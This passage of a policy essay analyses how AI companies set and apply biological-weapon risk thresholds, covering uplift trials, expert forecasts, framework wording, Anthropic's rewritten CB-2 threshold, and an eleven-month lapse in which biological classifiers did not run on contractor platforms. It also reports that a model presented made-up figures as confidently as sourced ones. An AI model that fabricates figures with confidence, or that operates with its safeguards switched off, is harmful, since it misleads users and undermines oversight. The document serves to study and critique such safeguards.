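- Expert-level scores on the VCT and ProtocolQA would be a precondition and would not trigger the floor alone, since models have already passed experts on the VCT.

The stage-by-stage estimates are missing, though existing exercises each supply part of what is needed. The RAND study of attack plans had a proper baseline but scored whole plans rather than individual stages. Anthropic's trials cover most of the process but cannot be replicated. A detailed stage-by-stage exercise exists for cyberattacks. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on such methods for the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling.

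The specification is a useful list of what to measure next, but it has two weaknesses. One is that Anterola and colleagues took the limit of 2 from Anthropic's trials rather than deriving it from a risk tolerance. Those trials compare scores on written protocols, and a protocol that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work. Even if it were, a limit of 2 would be too lax in the first version of the invented example and needlessly strict in the second.

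The other weakness is that uplift must be concentrated in three stages. Anterola and colleagues included this requirement because they thought gains in ideation and enhancement would leave the overall chance of success unchanged. Under their formula, that is true only if novices would nearly always succeed at those two stages without a model. If half of them would fail at ideation, help with that stage alone could double the risk without triggering the floor.

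The 90th percentile is a sensible choice. It means safeguards are required once the chance of exceeding the limit reaches 10%, which is the right cut-off if failing to require needed safeguards is nine times as bad as requiring needless ones.

### From a trial result to deaths a year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this procedure using estimates instead of invented numbers. It models epidemics that an individual or a group of up to five people might deliberately cause. The model has six parameters, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths, with estimates based on historical cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

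He then asked what would follow from two hypothetical trial results. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. In the other, AI helps such people write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. If both happened and nobody added safeguards, his estimates would change as follows:

| | Before | After both results |
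|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar but somewhat lower figures, with a median of 8,000 expected deaths per year after both results. They had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates, so their agreement supports the model less strongly than independent agreement would.

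If Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths is roughly right, a tolerance of 50 added deaths would permit an uplift factor of only 1.025, a 2.5% increase. No feasible trial could detect so small an increase. A regulator would have to accept many more added deaths or require safeguards on any model that might help an attacker at all.

Righetti also let the number of attempts change, whereas the invented example holds it fixed. More people may try an attack if they learn that it has become easier. In his model, raising graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and a large increase in graduates' willingness to attack, alone, leaves them below 33,000. Both changes together raise expected deaths above 100,000. In the invented example, one extra attempt a year combined with the permitted uplift of 1.25 would add 175 deaths instead of 50. Capability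 evaluations cannot measure whether more people would attempt an attack, because participants in a trial have no wish to attack anyone.

Righetti valued the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion and concluded that the result would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose because the $100 billion is a yearly average, while OpenAI's definition describes how bad an outcome would be if it happened. His estimates also cover only small groups, so they leave out any help that AI gives to larger organisations and states.

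### What forecasters expected, and what happened

Another way to link a test to a level of risk is expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting probability estimates from specialists. The largest such study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then said how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

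The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 extra deaths a year on average.

In a separate scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to get around safeguards, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate therefore depends on action by governments as well as AI companies. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends making such screening universal in the United States.

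Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thought models had probably also passed another of the milestones, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Later models have scored even higher on the VCT.

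Taken literally, the survey would now put the yearly risk at 1.5%, but there is some evidence against that reading. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey later in 2025, well after o3's result, 77 forecasters and experts gave a median of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The two groups are not strictly comparable, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. But if experts had thought this test result made an epidemic five times as likely, the later figure should have been higher.

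One possible explanation is that people who expected the milestone after 2030 were imagining a model that was also much better at everything else. When o3 reached it early, its other abilities had not kept pace. The same problem can arise whenever one test is used as a key risk indicator. If a score that once accompanied broad ability stops doing so, a threshold based on the old relationship will be in the wrong place.

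The later survey also provided a rare check on the experts themselves, because it asked them to predict the Active Site results before anyone knew them:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Skilled forecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the differences are noisy. Laboratory experience may make it harder to judge how a beginner would fare, which is a reason to include skilled forecasters on any panel that estimates uplift by stage. However, the fifth of respondents who predicted the trial most accurately had, before the results came out, put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, not far from the median of 0.3% for everyone.

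After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so a null result from one trial changed the forecasters' estimates only a little.

They also said how much risk they would expect if a future trial found that newer models helped more. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of people with AI models completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A regulator could derive a threshold from answers like these. If it tolerated a rise of 0.2 percentage points, to 0.5%, and risk rose steadily between the first two points, the threshold would be a success rate of about 15%, which a trial of moderate size could test for.

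A rise of 0.2 percentage points in annual risk is 20,000 times what HSE's industrial criterion would allow. When extended to an event that kills 100,000 people, that criterion gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. Based on the forecasters' answers, this limit would allow the success rate to rise by only 0.0005 percentage points. A regulator that adopted the limit could not enforce it through trials of novices, so it would have to require safeguards as a precaution.

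A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk fivefold only if it made every route to an outbreak five times as likely. The forecasters' smaller increase, roughly a doubling, makes sense because their definition included laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no help, and because someone who can complete the trial's tasks may still fail at other steps. A regulator that put the trial's uplift into the formula would overstate the added risk if the baseline included those accidents and attacks.

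### Are the numbers only opinion?

Critics can object that all of these estimates are opinions about attacks that have never happened. Peppin and colleagues described research on AI and biological risk up to late 2024 as often speculative, and a speculative judgement does not become evidence when it is put into a formula. Anterola and colleagues concede that more careful elicitation can sharpen estimates of biological risk but cannot validate them. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions even when using similar models. In the later Forecasting Research Institute survey, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

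The main reply is that every release accepts some level of risk, whether or not the company puts a number on it. Suppose a company treats a doubling of attackers' success as its limit and publishes no estimate of the baseline. If Righetti's baseline is right, the company is prepared to accept up to 2,000 added deaths a year from small groups alone. If the true baseline is 20 deaths, it accepts only 20. Without an estimate, neither the company nor the public can tell how much risk it has accepted.

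That reply is a reason to write the estimates down, but it doesn't show that they are good enough to set a threshold. Expected deaths in Righetti's survey were uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, so a threshold calculated from the median alone would be falsely precise. The literature he reviews recommends using simple models, publishing the reasoning, consulting a wide range of experts and including qualitative judgement alongside the figures.

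A regulator can still reach a decision from weak estimates when the whole plausible range falls on one side of the limit, as the two officials' estimates did. In the invented example, an overall uplift of 3.8 exceeds the tolerance at either death toll, but an uplift of 2 exceeds it only at the higher one. If the uplift is 2, the regulator can look for better evidence on the likely death toll, or decide openly which mistake it would rather make.

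## What thresholds have AI companies set, and how have they applied them?

The largest AI companies define their biological thresholds in words rather than deriving them from a tolerated number of deaths. The lower thresholds mostly concern helping novices make known weapons, while the upper ones concern helping experts make new weapons. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated models as having reached their lower thresholds as a precaution. The upper threshold became a practical question in June 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could help well-funded teams develop novel weapons but fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had changed that threshold's wording two weeks earlier.

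### How companies word their thresholds

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | How much help | Baseline |
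|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Design and use a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
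| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or an AI system working without people | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new one | "Enable", or complete the work itself | Not stated |
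| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | "Uplift" | Not stated |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so nearly all the help that chatbots now give counts towards its High threshold, even if a free rival already gives the same help. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example baseline for CB-2, which would exclude the help that early chatbots could give, though that was probably little for a team with doctorates. CB-1 has no stated baseline, so Anthropic could reach different verdicts from the same trial depending on the baseline it chose.

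Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk tolerance because it refers to expected harm, which depends on likelihood as well as severity. But the threshold doesn't specify how much additional expected harm is too much.

The words "significant" and "meaningful" don't specify how much help counts, or what kind. A model could save an attacker time or make the attack more likely to work. Suppose a model halves the time a trained biologist needs for a project that would have succeeded anyway. A company would call this significant help only if it counted time saved. Anthropic seems to count it, since it cited the hours that Mythos 5 could save experts as evidence on CB-1. That evidence is indirect, because CB-1 concerns people who are not experts.

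Other companies' frameworks from 2025 leave similar gaps. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" that would let someone without specialist knowledge reliably make and use a weapon. Microsoft's framework grades models from low to critical and refers to "significant capability uplift" without specifying the actor. Meta's most serious level applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. This is a much higher bar, because a model would not meet it if a rival model already gave an attacker the same help. xAI's framework relies mainly on how often a model answers requests that it should refuse, which tests the safeguard but gives little information about what the model could do without it.

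### The first precautionary decisions

Anthropic was the first of the three leading developers to apply its stronger biological safeguards, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the third level, ASL-3, for a model that reached the threshold for known weapons.

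Anthropic said it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. Opus 4 had done better than its predecessors on biological tests, so the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. ASL-3 added classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

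An earlier change to the policy had made this outcome likely. Until October 2024, the policy named the tests that would show whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic then dropped those tests, saying that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. The revised policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. By the time of Opus 4, models could pass most of the easy tests, so Anthropic could not make that case and applied the safeguards. It still set numerical signals for individual trials, such as the fivefold uplift it used for Opus 4, but the policy did not tie the decision to them.

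Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement eight days before the release. ASL-3 already did not require protection against insiders working for the most sophisticated states. Version 2.2 also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting around safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. This is a fair argument about novices, but because Anthropic changed the requirement days before it had to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was prompted by the argument or the deadline.

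OpenAI first treated a system as High in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI could also suspend users' accounts. It used the same approach for GPT-5 in August.

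In the same week as GPT-5, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. A user with the weights can remove the safeguards, so OpenAI trained the larger model further on biology, as an attacker might, and judged that it still did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI responded to a "cannot rule out" finding for GPT-5 by adding filters, but the same finding for gpt-oss would have left it no option but to withhold the weights. A developer of downloadable models therefore has a stronger incentive to find that a model is below the threshold, and needs better evidence for that finding.

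Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion from similar kinds of evidence. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level set below its CBRN threshold. Three months later it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold itself. The model gave accurate and sometimes actionable information, but its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to add significantly to the abilities of actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked whether they could rule out dangerous help, while Google DeepMind asked whether it had found enough dangerous help to meet its threshold. A model can be too capable for a company to rule out dangerous help and still not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, so the three companies' conclusions don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Opus 4 or GPT-5.

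### What changed in version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and ended the company's unconditional pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company says it cannot commit to the second set unilaterally.

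Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of their models will make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. This would probably require security at SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND.

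Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was uncertainty over whether its models had crossed the biological threshold. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic could still add safeguards to its own models, but it could not make a convincing public case that other companies and governments should act as well, which had been one of its original hopes for the thresholds. The other two reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements.

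Anthropic also presents the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that if careful developers pause and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument fits the race for more capable AI better than the release of a model that could help with biological weapons, because a company that withholds dangerous help reduces the risk unless attackers can get equally good help elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it applied ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, so the argument mainly concerns protection against states.

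The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing. In other cases the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But every company has that freedom, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to an option to pause as they could to its old pledge.

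In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether the company thinks it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the company's argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group set up to keep the company to its public mission.

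These rules require less outside scrutiny for biology than for automated AI research. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report leaves out information that reviewers would need. A model that crossed CB-2 would not trigger this requirement, though the trust can ask for a review.

The rule for unreleased models is similar. A Risk Report must include an unreleased model if it poses much greater risks of misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or of automated research, but not if it is only better at biology. This leaves a gap, because an attacker could steal an unreleased model.

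### The rewritten threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed three parts of its definition of CB-2 and added an example of a baseline in version 3.3 of the policy. It said it wanted the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern".

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team |
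| Help | Significantly helps them make or obtain, and use, a weapon | Replaces the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to a novel weapon |
| Harm | Potentially far beyond COVID-19 | Potentially comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Criticism has focused on the second row. A model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. In an invented example, a team has a 1% chance of making a novel weapon on its own, 10% with such a specialist and 4% with the model. The model quadruples the team's chance, which is significant help in the ordinary sense, but it does not replace the specialist.

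The change in the third row broadened the threshold. The February wording covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, whereas the May wording includes weapons that could do about as much. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon of that kind would cross the new threshold but not the old one. However, the May wording also narrowed the threshold in another respect, which mattered more for the decision that followed.

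Anthropic had a case for changing the wording. It had earlier said that a literal reading of the old threshold would already cover many models. A company cannot use a threshold that most recent models have crossed to decide which of them need more protection. Substitution is also easier to test for than significant help, because researchers can compare the work of a team that has the model with that of a recognised specialist. However, Anthropic could have kept the old threshold, recorded that its models had crossed it, and added the new one above it.

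### Why Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for a limited set of users. Anthropic's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, gave the company's conclusions on both biological thresholds.

Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had reached the CB-1 threshold. The model gave specific, actionable information and could combine knowledge from different fields in ways relevant to a catastrophic weapon. The company therefore treated the model as having reached it and kept the ASL-3 protections. It rated the remaining risk as low but not negligible.

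For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on people with relevant expertise. Specialists probed the model across the whole process of developing a weapon, and five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic scenario. Six biologists worked with skilled users of language models on a harmless version of the problem, to test whether such pairs could match world-leading specialists. Anthropic also ran two automated tests of how well the model could predict or design the properties of biological sequences. In one, it compared the model with 57 people recruited from the leading US specialists in applying machine learning to biology.

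Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most world-class experts because it was too weak at coming up with ideas for open-ended problems and at recovering from critical errors. The chemical tests showed a related weakness. The model presented made-up figures as confidently as figures it had found in a source, and a user could tell them apart only by working them out again. A specialist would help most at these points, so these weaknesses are a sensible reason to think that the model was not a substitute for one.

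But Anthropic also thought that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of developing a novel weapon. It thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. The company called its verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It judged the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

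The safeguards went further than the verdict required. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block advanced biological research as well as obvious requests about weapons. When one is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead. The classifiers have blocked some legitimate researchers' requests, though vetted researchers can apply for access to the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers broad in order to launch sooner and said it would make them more precise later.

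The verdict made less difference to ordinary users than it might seem. If Anthropic had said that the model crossed CB-2, its plan would have required stronger protection over a wider range of uses, but the new classifiers already provided much of that protection.

The verdict mattered more for security. If the model had been judged above CB-2, it would have fallen under Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, which calls for a strong argument that attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic could not have made that argument, because it thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's unguarded biological abilities. It also said that it did not think states were prioritising this, or that access to its model was a greater risk than access to others on the market. The recommendation is not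 binding, so crossing the threshold would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. But Anthropic would have had to state in its next Risk Report whether it met its own standard for a model of this kind.

### Was the verdict right?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new definition covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and omits other ways a model could help. If a team lacks only one piece of technical knowledge, a model with poor strategic judgement could still supply it, possibly in a single conversation. He also argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. He would allow thresholds to be relaxed, since companies would otherwise write only weak ones, but he thinks changing one just before a release should be much harder.

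Mowshworitz still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model is clearly dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to capture. The classifiers on Fable 5 fit the second pattern. If he is right, a company's published threshold does not reliably predict what the company will do, even when it acts reasonably.

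The model probably fell below the May definition, judging by the evidence Anthropic published. It is harder to tell whether it crossed the February one. Materially raising a team's chance of success sounds like significant help, but the older wording also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and the company did not say in its summary how bad the weapons could be. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing its verdict under both definitions. Any company that changes a threshold shortly before applying it could do the same with very little extra work, and readers could then see whether the change had affected the result.

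### What the August 2026 Risk Report revealed

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new CB-2 threshold.

The company also disclosed a failure in the safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the record-keeping. Outside firms hired the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the novice attackers described in CB-1.

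Anthropic later had another of its models search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks the lapse very probably did not increase real-world risk, but that it makes it more likely that other failures remain undiscovered.

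In February, Anthropic had rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms, and it has now corrected that rating to low. Outsiders had no other way to learn about the lapse, which shows the value of publishing such reports. The lapse also shows that a company can make a cautious decision about a threshold and then fail to carry it out fully for eleven months.

The report also contained something that companies' frameworks have mostly lacked, an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. As Mowshowitz relays it, Anthropic put the chance that a given actor attempts to develop a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. At the high end, the overall risk comes to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic also cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Ten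 such actors would produce both figures:

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1/50

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1/20,000.

Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low. He doubts that a large state that expected to succeed would try so rarely, and he points to past accidental releases. The range is also wide. For a weapon that killed 10 million people, it would run from 50 to 20,000 expected deaths a year. Anthropic calls the risk "low" without saying at what point in that range it would stop being low, or how much of the risk its own models add. The figures are still more useful than the word "low" alone, because critics can now dispute each term separately.

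Outside checks on the biological argument remain limited. The Next Web notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has not used its power to ask for an external review of the August report. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That finding doesn't apply to the biological argument, but it shows why independent review is useful.

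Anthropic may also have stronger models that have not completed the biological tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not intend to release an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos. The Next Web adds that this model has not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests.

### The same verdict on Mythos 5.1

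In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for its next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but finds the evidence limited. The determination relied mostly on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed how much the model helps with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also added no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

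The reviewers suspect that one of the existing automated tests understated the model's ability. In the RNA sequence modelling and design task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that people had between two and ten times the model's resources. Because models often do better on hard problems with a larger allowance, the reviewers ask Anthropic to raise it or to show how the score changes as it grows.

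Their main complaint is that Anthropic gave outside organisations an early version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological ones. Outside review matters most for a verdict like this, which depends on a few experts' opinions and which Anthropic holds with less confidence than before. SecureBio has already done this kind of review for a recent Risk Report, examining the unpublished evidence behind it and publishing its conclusions. Similar reviews before a release would also let outsiders check the verdict against the threshold definition in force when the tests began.

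## Where should red lines lie, and should warning levels come first?

A red line for AI and biological weapons can forbid making a weapon, releasing a capable model without safeguards, or building a model with a given ability at all. People who call for "AI red lines" often don't distinguish between these three, although each needs different evidence and a different enforcer.

| What the line forbids | Evidence of a breach | Who could enforce it | Main gap |
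|---|---|---|---|
| Making a biological weapon | What people did: purchases, laboratory work, messages, use of a model | Police and intelligence agencies, or other states if a government is responsible | Enforcers can act only once someone has started |
| Releasing a capable model without adequate safeguards | Tests of the model and of its safeguards | The developer today, or a regulator with power to block a release | Thieves could take an unreleased model |
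| Building a model with a given ability | Forecasts, and tests during training | Someone with access inside the company before a product exists | Nobody may foresee the ability |

### Making a weapon

Governments have had a red line on conduct since 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It bars member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, whatever tools they use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a further agreement specific to AI. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to the idea, quotes a report that Amodei hoped Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons when they met that month.

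The blog's main objection is that nobody could detect a violation in time. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but AI work takes place behind firewalls or on computers with no outside connection. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the convention, because the convention has no inspectors. Since the United States and China both belong to the convention, a ban limited to AI would also forbid little that is new. A promise by each government to stop its own companies from offering dangerous help would be more useful, but that would be a red line on release.

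A ban on conduct does little to deter a terrorist, who is already planning a serious crime. Enforcing the ban depends on detecting preparations, and AI companies now hold some of the evidence. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. But a company can detect such use only on its own servers, and it can't search a laboratory after closing an account.

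### Releasing a model without safeguards

Most company thresholds concern the release of a model. Applying one requires knowing what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. At present, the developer usually judges both.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead proposes making the government the enforcer, with legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a catastrophic risk, including a biological one. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These cut-offs spare small firms the cost of compliance, but a small firm could still release a dangerous model.

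A red line on release preserves a model's benefits, because a developer can keep a model that is useful for vaccine research if it restricts the dangerous uses. The line fails if the safeguards fail, and it does not protect against someone stealing the model before release.

### Building the ability at all

A red line against building a model would also address the risk of theft, because there would be no model to steal. But the enforcer would have to act before anyone could test the finished model, relying on forecasts from smaller models and on tests during training.

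In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a form of access that could help. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's and check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has committed to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. These limits would draw a red line at developing a capability, though not a biological one.

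A similar line is harder to draw in biology. Models' laboratory knowledge has tended to improve along with their general reasoning, even when developers were not aiming for it, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers. An absolute ban on these abilities could therefore stop much of general AI development. It is easier to defend a conditional ban, under which a company should not train a model that it expects to give experts substantial help with new weapons until it can protect that model from theft.

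Some campaign statements go further than this, perhaps unintentionally. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in 2024, scientists from China and the West proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, that forbids the ability even in a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a later campaign, wants governments to set precise limits before 2027, with ways to check and enforce them, according to the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*. These statements can help build political agreement, but words like "substantially" leave a regulator with the same problem as the companies' "significant" and "meaningful".

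### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who recommend a margin of safety, put numbers on "substantial". Under their proposal, a model poses an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack:

- raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
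- takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, if the gain is at least 10 points.

They place this level above a "detectable" gain and below a "severe" one. It is deliberately stricter than an earlier Anthropic red line, which a model reached when it brought non-experts up to expert level.

Raman and colleagues suggest a fixed red line that comes earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where developers might adapt as they go. They argue for an early line partly because users can get around nearly all current safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. They also note that a software company can often patch a flaw quickly, whereas physical defences against a biological attack are slower and more expensive to build.

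The trials described earlier show that the choice of test can determine whether a red line is crossed. On the Virology Capabilities Test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the halfway point between internet-only novices and experts was about 14%, and novices with models scored twice that. Their 31-point gain on the pathogen test also met the 25-point rule. But in the Active Site laboratory trial, novices with models did no better on the core sequence, and their 13.5-point advantage in growing cells fell short of 25 points. A regulator who accepted written tests as evidence about a stage of an attack would have declared the line crossed, while one who required laboratory work would not.

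The 25-point rule can also miss large increases in risk at the hardest stages. In the earlier four-stage example, an attacker had a 2% chance of success at the last stage. If a model raised that to 20%, the 18-point gain would not trigger the rule, but the overall chance of success would be ten times as high, and expected deaths would rise from 200 a year to 2,000. A regulator could fix this by adding a limit on the ratio between the chances of success with and without the model, for stages where success is rare.

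### Karnofsky's tripwires

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) uses "tripwire" to mean an AI capability that should require a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay release or development if those safeguards are not ready. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

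He reserves tripwires for cases where safeguards are difficult to add and there is either a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. If safeguards are easy to add, the developer should add them as soon as the risk looks plausible.

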